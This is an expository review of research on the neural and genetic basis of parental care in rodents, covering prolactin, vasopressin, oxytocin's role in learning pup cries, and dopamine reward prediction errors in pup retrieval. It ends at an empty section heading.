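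*A Neuro-hormonal Circuit for Paternal Behavior Controlled by a Hypothalamic Network Oscillation* (Stagkourakis, Smiley and colleagues, 2020) compares laboratory mice, whose fathers look after pups, with laboratory rats, whose fathers avoid them. In both species, dopamine neurons in the arcuate nucleus hold back the release of prolactin from the pituitary gland. These neurons fire in waves, about every six seconds in male rats and every two seconds in male mice. The slower rhythm sustains dopamine release while the faster one exhausts it, so male mice have more than four times as much prolactin in their blood as male rats.

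Virgin male mice had just as much prolactin as fathers, so prolactin cannot be what switches a male from killing pups to caring for them, though the switch may require it. Prolactin excited 11 of 13 galanin neurons recorded in the MPOA. Deleting the prolactin receptor from the MPOA before males mated made them poor fathers, with deficits on every measure except nest building.

The team also used light to slow the dopamine neurons of mouse fathers to the rat's rhythm. Prolactin fell to about a third of its level in control mice, and the fathers retrieved fewer pups. Speeding up the neurons, or killing them, raised prolactin above normal but did not improve care. Care seems to suffer only when prolactin falls below a threshold.

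Prolactin injections made rat fathers groom pups and crouch over them, but again had no effect on virgin males. However, the dose raised blood prolactin to the level of a nursing mother, more than 50 times that of a mouse father, so the experiment does not show that a mouse-like level would be enough to make rats paternal. In marmosets and some species of *Peromyscus*, a group of North American mice, fathers have higher prolactin levels than other males, unlike in laboratory mice.

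### What genes change between species

Deer mouse (*Peromyscus maniculatus*) fathers are promiscuous and do little for their pups, whereas fathers of the monogamous oldfield mouse (*Peromyscus polionotus*) build nests, lick pups and huddle over them as much as mothers do. Because the two species can interbreed, Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues were able to look for the genes responsible for this difference (*The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, 2017).

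The researchers first tested whether the difference in parental care between deer mice and oldfield mice was learned. Pups raised from birth by parents of the other species generally grew up to care for young like their own species. Male deer mice raised by oldfield mice differed slightly from other deer mice, but they licked and retrieved their pups less, so they had not picked up their foster parents' habits.

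Bendesky and colleagues then crossed the two species and bred the hybrids with one another to produce 769 second-generation hybrids, each with a different mixture of the two species' DNA. If a stretch of DNA affects care, hybrids with the oldfield version should on average behave differently from hybrids with the deer mouse version. The researchers found 12 such stretches, or loci, and 8 of them had different effects in males and females. Oldfield mothers and fathers may therefore have evolved similar levels of care partly through different genes.

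Some loci affected several kinds of care, including one on chromosome 12 that influenced how much fathers huddled, licked and retrieved. Others affected fewer behaviours, and two affected only nest building. Consistent with this, hybrid males that huddled more also licked more, with a correlation of 0.88, but nest building was only weakly related to the other behaviours.

The locus with the strongest effect, on chromosome 4, influenced nest building and contained several hundred genes. The best candidate was the gene for vasopressin, a signalling molecule closely related to oxytocin. This gene was 2.8 times as active in the hypothalamus of deer mice, the poorer nest builders, as in that of oldfield mice. When the researchers put vasopressin into the brains of oldfield parents, they built worse nests but otherwise cared for their pups as before. In house mice, activating vasopressin neurons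 in the paraventricular nucleus also reduced nest building, and inhibiting them increased it.

These experiments show that vasopressin can suppress nest building. Vasopressin is therefore a likely cause of the species difference, but this is not proven because nobody swapped only the vasopressin gene between the species. Its effects also vary between species. Jamieson and Kohl report that vasopressin in the brain increases maternal care in rats.

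Evolution can also change the numbers of particular cell types. *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice* compared the same two species and found four types of preoptic cell that were more numerous in one than in the other. Two of these types might help explain the difference in parental care, though this inference rests on what they are known to do elsewhere. Paternal care can evidently evolve in more than one way. *Post-mating parental behavior trajectories differ across four species of deer mice* found that two *Peromyscus* species that evolved monogamy independently follow quite different time courses towards high levels of care.

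### Striped mice that care or attack depending on company

Males of the same species can also differ greatly in how they treat pups. African striped mice that live alone for about two months after weaning tend to nurture pups, including unrelated ones, while males housed in groups often ignore or kill them. The Transmitter's *Single gene sways caregiving circuits, behavior in male mice* describes a 2026 study that traced much of this variation to agouti, a gene better known for controlling coat colour.

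Males that did not care for pups had more agouti activity in the MPOA. When the Princeton researchers used a virus to increase agouti in the brain, males lost interest in pups and some became aggressive. Moving aggressive males out of their groups lowered their agouti within 16 days and made them more tolerant. Caring and uncaring males had similar types of MPOA cell, so the gene seems to turn down a circuit they all have.

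The virus experiment is good evidence that agouti can suppress care, but the gene's role in nature is less clear. Neville Pillay, a biologist who was not involved, points out that wild striped mice of both sexes help look after young when they live in groups, contrary to what the laboratory groups would suggest. The researchers also do not know which feature of group life raises agouti.

Both the striped mouse gene and the prolactin system affect how readily a male cares for pups, but not which pups he cares for. Bendesky and colleagues tested whether deer mouse parents respond to something particular to their own species by giving them pups of the other species. In general, both mothers and fathers treated these pups like their own. A male rodent evidently inherits detectors for a few features of newborns, a switch between attack and care, and thresholds that set how easily the switch flips.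 Male house mice also inherit a timer. There is little sign that any of these males inherits a more detailed description of his young, and most do not need one because of the timing of birth.

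## How female mice learn to answer a pup's cry

A mouse pup stranded outside the nest cries at about 40 to 80 kilohertz, above the range of human hearing. Pups start calling soon after birth, while they are still deaf, and pups raised by foster parents of another strain do not copy that strain's calls, so the cry is largely inborn. The response depends more on experience. Mothers follow the sound to the pup and carry it home, but most virgin females that have never lived with pups do not. After a few days in a cage with a mother and her litter, most virgins start retrieving pups, and they soon do so about as quickly and reliably as the mother.

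Marlin, Mitre and colleagues, in *Oxytocin enables maternal behaviour by balancing cortical inhibition* (2015), tested retrieval in a small arena. They covered a few pups with nesting material in one corner, put one pup in the opposite corner and gave the female two minutes to bring it back. Each session had ten trials before an injection or infusion and ten after. Fewer than 1% of mothers failed to retrieve. The researchers excluded from later tests the inexperienced virgins that retrieved at least one pup at the first screening or mauled pups, about 30% of the group.

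The results therefore describe virgins that did not respond to pups at first. This helps explain why Wu and colleagues found that virgin females usually care for pups without training. Their study also differed in that they watched mice in their own cages and counted grooming and crouching as care. Testing also gives the mice practice, and Gross notes in a thesis that virgins can start retrieving after repeated tests, even if they have never lived with a litter.

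### Oxytocin in the auditory cortex

Marlin and colleagues housed non-retrieving virgins with a mother and litter and tested them over several days. They injected some virgins with oxytocin and others with salt water before the tests. They used light to activate oxytocin neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus in a third group. Virgins given salt water generally needed at least two days to start retrieving, but with oxytocin some started within hours.

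The team then targeted the auditory cortex, which processes sound. Oxytocin neurons send fibres to the auditory cortex on both sides of the brain, but more cells on the left carry the oxytocin receptor. Oxytocin in the left auditory cortex alone was enough to make females start retrieving pups sooner.

| Treatment | Where the virgins lived | Time of count | Treated virgins retrieving | Salt-water controls retrieving |
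|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin injection | With mother and litter | Within 12 hours | 20 of 36 | 6 of 27 |
| Light on oxytocin neurons | With mother and litter | Within 12 hours | 5 of 7 | 6 of 27 |
| Oxytocin injection | Apart from mothers and pups | After 6 days | 9 of 19 | 2 of 16 |
| Oxytocin into left auditory cortex | With mother and litter | Within 12 hours | 12 of 16 | 3 of 11 |
| Light on oxytocin fibres in left auditory cortex | With mother and litter | Within 12 hours | 7 of 8 | 3 of 11 |

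The virgins that lived apart met pups only during the tests, so they could not have learned from a mother. Oxytocin helped them too, but more slowly. After two days, only 4 of the 19 treated mice had retrieved pups, not clearly better than the controls.

Activating oxytocin neurons can also release other signalling molecules, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of oxytocin itself. Ahmed, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optopharmacological tools for precise spatiotemporal control of oxytocin signaling*, avoided this problem by making an inactive form of oxytocin that ultraviolet light converts into the normal hormone. Releasing oxytocin this way also made maternal behaviour start sooner.

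To find out what changes in the cortex, Marlin and colleagues recorded from single neurons in anaesthetised mice while playing pup cries. Neurons in the left auditory cortex fired reliably in mothers and experienced virgins, but hardly responded in naive virgins. Pure tones produced similar responses in all three groups, so the difference was specific to cries. An earlier study, *Auditory Cortical Detection and Discrimination Correlates with Communicative Significance* (Liu and Schreiner, 2007), found that a cry evoked about as many impulses in virgins as in mothers, but that the mothers' response generally peaked earlier and was more concentrated in time.

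Marlin and colleagues explain this by the balance between excitatory signals, which make a neuron more likely to fire, and inhibitory signals, which make it less likely to fire. Both were about as strong in naive virgins as in experienced mice, but in the naive animals they did not match. A call that evoked strong excitation might evoke weak inhibition, or inhibition at the wrong moment. In experienced females, the two rose and fell together. Across different calls, the correlation between their strengths was 0.67 in mothers and 0.62 in experienced virgins, but −0.13 in naive virgins. Closely matched inhibition leaves a neuron only brief periods to fire, so it tends to fire at the same points each time the call plays.

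Oxytocin can produce this match between excitation and inhibition in naive virgins. The team played cries to them for three to five minutes while applying oxytocin to the auditory cortex or releasing it there with light. Inhibition weakened within about a minute. Excitation in response to the cries then grew by more than 40%, and over the next hour or so inhibition recovered and adjusted to match it. One to three hours after the pairing, the correlation between the timing of excitation and inhibition had risen from about zero to 0.24, close to the 0.30 found in mothers.

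Oxytocin thus works as a teaching signal. It temporarily makes the cortex easier to change, and the sounds that arrive during that time presumably determine which connections change. Because the mice were anaesthetised during pairing, the experiment could not show whether a few minutes of it would also make them retrieve pups, but the infusions into the left auditory cortex of awake mice suggest that the change affects behaviour.

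### An inborn rhythm and a learned range

A pup's calls come in series, and the gap between calls varies. A female that responded only to the most common gap would miss many pups. In 2020, Schiavo, Valtcheva and colleagues used this variation to separate what virgin females respond to before they have cared for pups from what they learn to respond to (*Innate sensitivity and plastic mechanisms in auditory cortex for reliable maternal behavior*).

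Cries with gaps of 75 to 375 milliseconds prompted retrieval, and the auditory cortex of experienced females responded across this whole range. The cortex of naive virgins responded mainly to the most common gaps, and their behaviour was likewise more sensitive to cries with a typical rhythm than to faster or slower ones.

The narrow tuning arose because some synapses weaken briefly when signals pass through them in quick succession. In naive virgins, the inhibitory inputs to cortical neurons weakened most at the typical rhythm of a cry, which let the excitation through. Genes could plausibly specify a detector like this without encoding a description of a pup, because they control how quickly a type of synapse weakens and recovers.

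Schiavo and colleagues then followed groups of neurons while virgin females lived with a mother and litter. Excitatory neurons came to respond to a wider range of rhythms. Inhibitory neurons, which had responded similarly to all rhythms, became more selective and marked the edge of that range, so the mice also learned which sounds to leave out.

To test whether the wider tuning was learned or was inborn and merely switched on by contact with pups, the researchers played artificial calls with rhythms they chose while the virgins lived with the litter. The responses of both the neurons and the mice shifted to match the artificial calls. This is the best evidence that the range comes from what a female hears, because a range fixed in advance would not have shifted.

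The team also used light to silence different parts of the system. Without activity in the auditory cortex, virgins could not learn the specific features of the calls. Silencing the oxytocin system had a broader effect, impairing both the learning of retrieval and the change in rhythm tuning. These results fit the idea that oxytocin permits learning and the cortex supplies what the mouse learns.

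The evidence that the original tuning is inborn is weaker. Most naive virgins do not retrieve pups, although NYU Langone described female mice as instinctively hurrying to fetch crying ones. A bias towards one rhythm is much less than an instinct to fetch, and even the bias might not be wholly inborn. Laboratory mice grow up among littermates, and their ears open at about 10 or 11 days old, so a virgin may have heard other pups cry before anyone tested her. A stricter experiment would raise females out of earshot of other pups. Schiavo and colleagues did establish that the tuning exists before any experience of caring for pups.

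Experience increases only some of the auditory cortex's responses to pup calls. *Genetic tagging of active neurons in auditory cortex reveals maternal plasticity* found that more neurons in mothers responded to ultrasonic cries, but found no such increase for wriggling calls, the low-pitched sounds that prompt a mother to lick her pups. *Experience-Dependent Coding of Time-Dependent Frequency Trajectories by Off Responses* found that the burst of activity at the start of an ultrasonic call weakened with experience.

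Female mice can also learn to find pups using a sound that no pup makes. When researchers played a sound from the arm of a T-shaped maze where a pup was about to appear, females learned within a week to follow it and remembered it for at least two weeks. The learning that helps a female recognise real cries can therefore also teach her to respond to any sound that reliably comes with pups.

### Learning from the mother

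Virgin female mice learn to retrieve pups faster when they live with a mother and her litter than when they live with pups alone. Carcea, López Caraballo and colleagues (2021) filmed cages day and night for *Oxytocin neurons enable social transmission of maternal behaviour*. The 14 virgins housed with a mother and litter began retrieving reliably on the second day, earlier than the 10 housed with only pups.

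The films showed that when a virgin left the nest, the mother often chased her back. Mothers did this hundreds of times, but rarely when there were no pups in the cage. The more often a mother herded a virgin on the first day, the more the virgin retrieved pups at the end of that day (correlation 0.75). Herding may not be the cause, since a virgin that tolerates pups might also be easier to herd.

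However, recordings from the virgins' paraventricular nucleus suggest how herding could help. Neurons there, including oxytocin neurons, became more active when a mother herded the virgin or when the virgin first entered the nest. They responded less when the virgin chased the mother, entered an empty nest or heard pups cry.

Mothers also dropped pups and carried them back about once every two hours, and neurons in the watching virgin's paraventricular nucleus responded to this too. To test whether watching was enough, the team showed other virgins ten retrievals a day for four days, without housing them with the mother.

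- With no barrier between them and the mother, 11 of 15 virgins learned to retrieve.
- Behind a transparent barrier, 12 of 19 learned.
- Behind an opaque barrier, 2 of 18 learned.

The virgins behind the transparent barrier had no physical contact with the mother or pups during the demonstrations, so seeing them was evidently important. The sight may have helped by activating the virgins' oxytocin neurons, rather than by giving them a behavior to copy. The superior colliculus, the largely inborn visual system in the midbrain, sends signals to these neurons. When the researchers stimulated this connection with light in virgins behind an opaque barrier, 4 of 5 learned to retrieve, against 1 of 6 controls. Copying may still play a part, since some neurons in the paraventricular nucleus fired both when a virgin watched retrieval and when she later did it herself.

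The stimulation carried no information about how to pick up a pup. If the result holds in larger groups, watching helps virgins partly by boosting their oxytocin neurons while pups are crying nearby. They may already have the movements needed for retrieval, as the inborn parts of mouse parenting suggest.

Carcea and colleagues also tested whether oxytocin had to act in the auditory cortex. When they blocked its receptors on the left side before each demonstration, only 2 of 10 virgins learned, compared with 7 of 9 that received salt water. Among virgins born without the receptor, 3 of 10 learned behind a transparent barrier, compared with 12 of 19 normal virgins. That second difference could be due to chance, so the local block is the better evidence.

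The researchers recorded from the paraventricular nucleus and the auditory cortex at the same time in four virgins. Even before these mice had started to retrieve pups, cries tended to evoke larger responses in the cortex on trials when the paraventricular neurons were more active. So the two events that Marlin and colleagues paired artificially also seem to coincide when a virgin watches a mother care for pups.

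### How cries trigger oxytocin release in mothers

In mothers, the cry itself can activate the oxytocin system. Valtcheva, Issa and colleagues (2023), in *Neural circuitry for maternal oxytocin release induced by infant cries*, played 30 to 40 seconds of recorded cries to awake mothers. The average firing rate of oxytocin neurons rose slowly from 2.9 to 5.0 impulses a second and stayed elevated after the sound stopped. Pure tones, adult calls and artificial sweeps that kept key features of a cry did not produce this rise.

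The signal reaches the oxytocin neurons through the posterior intralaminar nucleus, a small part of the thalamus, rather than directly from the auditory cortex. This nucleus receives some input from the auditory cortex but more from the inferior colliculus, a hearing centre in the midbrain. Stimulating fibres from the inferior colliculus triggered responses in 10 of 12 neurons tested in the nucleus, while stimulating fibres from the auditory cortex did so in 4 of 13.

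A single signal from the thalamus was too weak to make an oxytocin neuron fire, but repeated signals reduced the inhibition these neurons received, probably by removing receptors for an inhibitory transmitter from their surface. The neurons then responded more readily to other inputs for at least 20 minutes. Cries kept the thalamic nucleus active for a second or more, whereas tones did so for less than 50 milliseconds. When the researchers used light to imitate the brief response to tones, inhibition stayed the same. The neurons may therefore respond more to cries than to tones partly because cries keep the thalamus active for longer.

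Valtcheva and colleagues next suppressed the thalamic neurons that project to the paraventricular nucleus. Mothers no longer preferred a loudspeaker playing cries. They still retrieved real pups, but their success fell in the last five of ten trials. When five pups were outside the nest at once, the mothers retrieved them as quickly as before. This route seems to sustain a mother's response, which other signals can start.

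In rats, suckling also activates neurons in the same thalamic nucleus, and Jamieson and Kohl report that these neurons contribute to oxytocin release. A nursing mother therefore has a source of oxytocin that does not depend on recognising a cry.

Valtcheva and colleagues did not see a significant response to cries in the oxytocin neurons of virgins, so a virgin cannot rely on the cry to release the oxytocin that helps her learn it. Experiments by Carcea and colleagues suggest that herding, entering the nest and watching a mother release oxytocin instead. It is less clear what enables cries to trigger oxytocin release in mothers. Pregnancy, birth, nursing or simply experience of pups could be responsible, and testing virgins that have already learned to retrieve pups would help distinguish between these causes.

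### The auditory cortex after learning

Experienced females still need the auditory cortex to retrieve pups reliably. When Marlin and colleagues temporarily silenced the left side in 16 mice that already retrieved pups, retrieval success fell from 97% to 49%. Silencing the right side in five mice had no statistically clear effect, though a modest effect could go undetected in so few mice.

Oxytocin in the auditory cortex seems to matter much less by this stage. Drugs that blocked its receptors there lowered retrieval from 96% to 80% in eight mice and from 100% to 87% in another three, but neither drop was statistically significant. Carcea and colleagues found that silencing oxytocin neurons delayed the start of retrieval but had little effect afterwards. Oxytocin can still affect experienced mothers through other parts of the brain. Valtcheva and colleagues reduced retrieval by blocking oxytocin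 receptors in the ventral tegmental area, part of the brain's reward system.

The importance of the left auditory cortex is still hard to explain. Yuan and Hou (2015), in a commentary on Marlin and colleagues' work, asked what makes oxytocin receptors more common there. McRae, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Maternal experience alters brain-wide representation of infant cries*, found more active cells in the left auditory cortex than in the right even when they played no cries. The asymmetry may therefore not be specific to cries.

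The LessWrong post *on oxytocin sensitive neurons in auditory cortex* concludes that the neurons studied by Marlin and colleagues are not important for explaining how social instincts connect to learned concepts. There is a good case for part of this view. Oxytocin changes how the cortex responds to a cry, but that alone does not explain why a female that hears the cry wants to fetch the pup. An explanation also needs a connection from the learned response in the cortex to the care circuit in the hypothalamus, and at least one branch of that circuit does not respond to recorded cries.

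Silencing the left auditory cortex halved retrieval, and blocking oxytocin there stopped most virgins from learning, so the post's conclusion goes too far if it means that the auditory cortex has only a minor role. The signal also travels to the temporal association cortex, which receives strong input from the primary auditory cortex. When Tasaka, Feigin and colleagues (2020) silenced the neurons there that respond to ultrasonic calls, mothers showed a weaker preference for sounds in a retrieval test.

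### Sound and smell together

Marlin and colleagues silenced the left auditory cortex in 16 mice, and 11 still retrieved a pup at least once, so a crying pup must offer cues other than its cry. In experiments by Valtcheva and colleagues, mothers also approached a real crying pup sooner than a loudspeaker playing cries.

To test sound without smell, McRae and colleagues let females choose between a loudspeaker playing pup cries and one playing white noise, in an arena that had never held pups or their bedding. Mothers preferred the cries during the first two minutes. Neither naive nor experienced virgins did, although the experienced virgins retrieved real pups as successfully as mothers did. Earlier tests of this kind had usually exposed the mice beforehand to pup odour, which strengthens the auditory cortex's response to cries in experienced females.

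Experienced virgins, then, may learn to respond to a cry only when they also smell pups. But the mothers in this study had each raised two litters, while the experienced virgins had spent only three to six days with one, so the difference could come from the amount of practice rather than from pregnancy and birth. Virgins that had lived with pups for several weeks would make a fairer comparison.

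McRae and colleagues also measured activity across 215 brain regions after half an hour with or without cries, using the protein made by *c-fos* as a marker. Cries raised the average correlation between regions' activity in naive virgins but lowered it in mothers and experienced virgins. The networks of regions that responded to cries had fewer but stronger connections in mothers than in naive virgins. Experienced virgins fell in between, though they did not differ clearly from either group.

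This suggests that experience makes the response more selective well beyond the auditory cortex. The evidence is indirect because the correlations compare activity levels across mice and do not follow signals within one brain. The study also had too few animals to compare individual regions reliably, and only two regions passed the statistical correction for testing so many.

Hearing also matters beyond retrieval. Mother rodents usually cope with the loss of one sense, but *Parental state dynamically reshapes auditory processing of offspring vocalizations in zebra finches* cites work in which deafened mouse mothers gave much less care and their pups grew more slowly. One likely reason is that a deaf mother misses wriggling calls as well as ultrasonic cries. Wriggling calls prompt licking, nest building and changes of nursing position, so a mother who can't hear them may find a pup by smell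 but not know what it needs.

### Is oxytocin necessary?

Some virgin female mice learn to answer a pup's cry without extra oxytocin, and a few learn without its receptor. The strongest challenge to the idea that parental care depends on oxytocin comes from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs. When Berendzen and colleagues (2023) disabled the voles' oxytocin receptor gene, mothers still gave birth to live young, and the parents cared for them and raised them to weaning.

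In the voles, other systems, such as vasopressin, may have compensated for the missing oxytocin receptor during development. Oxytocin might also act through vasopressin receptors. When Ahmed and colleagues tested cultured cells that carried a vasopressin receptor, oxytocin activated them, though the response was less than half as strong as in cells with the oxytocin receptor. Removing one receptor may therefore leave some of oxytocin's effects in place. This makes the vole result compatible with a normal role for oxytocin, but experimenters would still have to demonstrate that compensation occurs.

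A stronger reply is that the vole and mouse experiments measured different things. Berendzen and colleagues tested whether vole parents could rear their young. The teams led by Marlin, Schiavo and Carcea studied how quickly inexperienced female mice learn to retrieve pups and what changes in the cortex when they do. A vole mother that was slow to learn her pups' cries could still find them by smell and touch, and raise them.

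Species also differ in what they need oxytocin for. Mice that lack oxytocin or its receptor cannot release milk, but the vole mothers evidently could. The mouse experiments show that oxytocin speeds up learning about cries, and that blocking it in the auditory cortex can prevent a virgin mouse from learning by observation, but they do not show that every parent needs it. To test this more closely in voles, researchers could block the receptor only in adults that had not yet met any young, then measure how quickly they learned to respond to cries.

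## How pups become rewarding to their mothers

Female rats will press a lever to get access to pups. Mice will too, and *Wired for motherhood* describes an experiment in which nursing mice pressed much more often than virgins. Mice have no inborn interest in levers, so access to pups must be able to give value to things that are not genetically specified. The same process could give value to a pup's cry once the auditory cortex has learned to represent it.

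### Pups or cocaine?

Researchers have tested how rewarding pups are by comparing them with cocaine. In *Infralimbic Cortex Biases Preference Decision Making for Offspring over Competing Cocaine-Associated Stimuli*, Pereira and Morrell (2020) used a box with two distinctive compartments joined by a neutral one. On four consecutive days, each mother rat spent an hour with her eight pups in one compartment and later, after a cocaine injection, half an hour in the other. Eight days after giving birth, she could move freely around the box for an hour, with no pups or cocaine present.

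The result of such a test depends on its timing. Mattson (2001), in *Comparison of two positive reinforcing stimuli*, found that mothers preferred the pup compartment on day 8 after birth but the cocaine compartment on days 10 and 16, plausibly because older pups need less care. The dose matters too. Pereira and Morrell chose 1 milligram per kilogram because it split mothers fairly evenly between the two compartments, while Mattson used ten times as much. Jamieson and Kohl report that pups can also outdo cocaine when mothers must press a lever for a reward, but the Mattson and the Pereira and Morrell studies measured only where mothers chose to spend time, not how hard they would work.

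Mothers can find pups rewarding and still not choose them. Pereira and Morrell briefly silenced parts of the prefrontal cortex just before the day 8 test. When they silenced the infralimbic area, 7 of 9 mothers preferred the cocaine compartment and none preferred the pup compartment. When they silenced the neighbouring prelimbic area, 5 of 7 preferred the pup compartment and none preferred the cocaine compartment. Neither treatment changed a mother's preference when only one of the rewards was on offer, so both rewards kept their value. These areas seem to matter when a mother has to choose between pups and cocaine.

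### From the preoptic area to the reward system

Michael Numan, whose lesion experiments linked maternal care to the MPOA, also helped develop the leading account of how pups come to motivate a mother. It involves the nucleus accumbens (the lower part of the striatum) and the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the accumbens and helps turn motivation into movement.

1. Hormones make the MPOA more responsive to pups.
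2. The MPOA activates dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area.
3. These neurons release dopamine in the accumbens, where it quietens cells that normally inhibit the ventral pallidum.
4. The pallidum can then respond to the sounds, smells and touch of pups, and the mother approaches them.

The dopamine system also responds to food and drugs. In this model it becomes involved in parenting because the MPOA responds to pups.

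Fang and colleagues (2018) studied the second step in mice. They found that oestrogen-sensitive MPOA cells inhibit cells in the ventral tegmental area that do not make dopamine, according to Day and Shea in *Dopamine dynamics underlying maternal motivation and reward*. Those cells normally restrain the dopamine neurons, so inhibiting them lets the dopamine neurons fire more. Inactivating the MPOA cells disrupted pup retrieval. Fuentes, Morishita and colleagues (2022) report in *Experience-Regulated Neuronal Signaling in Maternal Behavior* that activating the MPOA cells makes mice approach and retrieve pups.

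These MPOA cells may also act through other regions. But stimulating the galanin neurons that project to the ventral tegmental area makes mice work harder to reach pups, which is more specific evidence that this projection matters.

Drugs or toxins that reduce dopamine in the accumbens disrupt maternal behaviour, yet several studies that destroyed or silenced the accumbens itself found little effect on retrieval or nursing. The model can explain both results, because the accumbens keeps inhibiting the pallidum when it lacks dopamine but not when it is destroyed or silenced. Consistent with this, silencing the pallidum interrupts retrieval. However, damage limited to the outer part of the accumbens, the shell, also impairs retrieval, which the simple version of the model does not predict.

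Dopamine seems to matter more for some kinds of care than for others. Day and Shea describe experiments in which dopamine-blocking drugs made mother rats retrieve and lick their pups less but nurse them more. A mother less inclined to fetch her pups may simply spend longer lying with them.

More dopamine activity does not always mean better care. In *Altered Dopamine Signaling in Naturally Occurring Maternal Neglect* (2008), Gammie, Edelmann and colleagues studied a line of mice in which about 17% of mothers let their litters die. The neglectful mothers had more active cells than attentive mothers in both the ventral tegmental area and the accumbens. This extra activity might have caused the neglect or resulted from it, but a shortage of dopamine cannot explain these cases.

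### How a prediction error teaches

Dopamine can also teach, through the reward prediction error:

error = reward received − reward expected

After each attempt, the animal adjusts its expectation by a fraction of the error:

new expectation = old expectation + learning rate × error

The numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Touching a pup is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and on the fourth attempt the pup is missing.

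| Attempt | Reward expected | Reward received | Error | New expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.88 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.72 |

The pup is as rewarding on the third attempt as on the first, but the prediction error is only a quarter as large. If dopamine neurons signal this error, their response to pups should shrink as a female gains experience, even though she values pups as much as before.

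In *A reinforcement learning algorithm shapes maternal care in mice* (2022), Xie, Huang and colleagues in Stephen Shea's laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor recorded from dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area while virgin females retrieved pups. The neurons' activity rose when a female touched a pup and peaked just after she lifted it. At first, this response was about as large as the response to an unexpected treat.

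In six virgin mice that lived with a mother and litter, the signal was largest on the day the pups were born and fell sharply over the following days. Seven others met pups only in one short session a day. Their signal stayed large over six days of testing, and they were worse at retrieving pups. Three lived apart from the litter but had about 24 trials a day, and their signal fell much as it did in the first group. This suggests that the decline depends on practice rather than on living with pups, though three mice is a very small group.

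*A Scientometric Approach to Review the Role of the Medial Preoptic Area* reports a seemingly opposite trend, in which pups trigger a larger release of dopamine in the accumbens shell of more experienced females. The two findings may be compatible, because the total dopamine released during a long visit with pups could grow with experience while the brief burst at first contact shrinks.

Xie and colleagues also found that after a large dopamine signal, a female tended to approach the next pup faster than she had approached the last one. They concluded that each signal adjusts the next attempt. This evidence is weakened by the fact that large signals also tended to occur on slow trials, since a mouse that has just been unusually slow will probably be faster next time regardless of the dopamine signal.

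A second experiment tested expectation more directly. Thirteen virgin mice waited outside a chamber with a sliding door. One tone usually meant they could reach a pup inside, and another usually meant they could not. Few of the mice responded much to the tones. However, on trials when they could reach a pup, their response to the door opening grew with training, while their response to touching the pup shrank.

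On up to a tenth of trials, the researchers presented a pup unexpectedly or withheld one the mouse expected. Unexpected pups produced a larger signal than expected ones. When an expected pup was missing, the signal dipped slightly after the mouse had searched for the pup. This is good evidence that the neurons signal a prediction error and do not simply respond to pups.

The experiment also shows how a learned cue can become linked to an inborn drive. Mice have no inborn interest in sliding doors, but the door came to activate their dopamine neurons because it predicted a pup. The learning rule may be inborn. The Transmitter describes experiments suggesting that inhibitory signals from the striatum reach dopamine neurons just after a burst of activity. The neurons in effect subtract what has just happened from what is happening now, which is roughly the calculation needed to shift a response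 from a reward to an earlier cue.

A system like this can also learn the wrong target. Cocaine raises dopamine levels directly, so a compartment where a mother received the drug can become as attractive as the one where she met her pups.

### Silencing dopamine neurons during learning

To test whether the dopamine signal drives learning, Xie and colleagues used light to silence dopamine neurons in seven virgin mice. On alternate trials, they did this whenever the mouse's snout came within about three centimetres of a pup. These mice were at first much slower to bring pups back than eight controls, and they needed more trials to reach the same performance. Most of the delay came before they reached the pup, and they then took only slightly longer than controls to pick it up and leave.

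The mice were just as slow on trials without the light, so the effects of the silencing must have built up over earlier trials, rather than the silencing simply disrupting movement or attention in the moment.

This experiment is the strongest evidence that mice learn to approach pups through dopamine. But dopamine neurons normally fire less when an outcome is worse than expected, so silencing them with light may have mimicked that signal and trained the mice to keep away, rather than only removing a reward. In either case, dopamine activity at the moment of contact affects how readily a mouse approaches the next pup.

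All of these mice were virgins, and new mothers have far less time to learn. In *Wired for motherhood*, mothers retrieved a pup almost as soon as they sniffed it, while virgins hesitated on the first day of testing. Gradual learning from reward can explain how virgins improve, but not why new mothers are interested immediately. Hormones acting on the MPOA before they give birth are a more likely cause.

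### When expected pups do not appear

In *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*, Pérez-Gozalbo, Gutiérrez-Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied disappointment in mother rats. Ten mothers and ten virgins lived in pairs. Four days in a row, the researchers removed the pups for an hour, moved the females to a test room and then returned the pups. On the fifth day, half the females did not get the pups back.

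The researchers then looked for active cells in the tail of the ventral tegmental area, a group of neurons that inhibit dopamine neurons. Mothers left without pups had more active cells there than mothers reunited with their pups or virgins left without pups. The virgins had never retrieved the pups and probably did not find them rewarding, so the pups' absence would have caused them little disappointment.

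This fits the dip that Xie and colleagues recorded when an expected pup was missing, since activity in the tail should reduce dopamine firing. But the rat study is much less direct, because it relied on *c-fos* rather than live recordings. It also found no difference in the ventral tegmental area itself and had only five animals in each group.

A more serious problem is that the mothers left without pups had also been separated from them for longer. To rule out distress as the cause, the researchers would need to take mothers separated for just as long and test them in a room where pups had never been returned.

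### Oxytocin in the accumbens at birth

Oxytocin may help pups become rewarding around the time of birth. Heather Caldwell's laboratory found that 67% of mouse mothers born without the oxytocin receptor abandoned their pups, compared with 20% of normal mothers.

To find out where the oxytocin receptor matters, Witchey, Haupt and Caldwell (*Oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens shell*, 2024) first measured brain activity an hour after birth. Mothers without the receptor had more active cells in the accumbens shell than normal mothers and fewer in the ventral pallidum. We would expect this from Numan's model if oxytocin helps quieten the accumbens, freeing the pallidum to respond to pups.

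The team then took adult females that had developed normally and, before they mated, used a virus to delete the receptor from the accumbens shell. By two days after birth, 5 of 7 had abandoned their litters, compared with 1 of 8 controls. But some did care for their pups, and only 2 of 5 abandoned a second litter, so maternal care does not strictly require the receptor in this region.

Deleting the receptor from part of the thalamus did not increase abandonment, which suggests that the effect depends on where the receptor is deleted. But this comparison is weak because 3 of the 6 control mothers in that experiment abandoned their litters.

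Virgins again differed from mothers. Virgin females that lacked the oxytocin receptor throughout the forebrain retrieved pups faster than normal virgins on the first day. Oxytocin in the accumbens therefore seems to help start care after birth, but virgins can start retrieving without it.

### Which part of a pup is rewarding?

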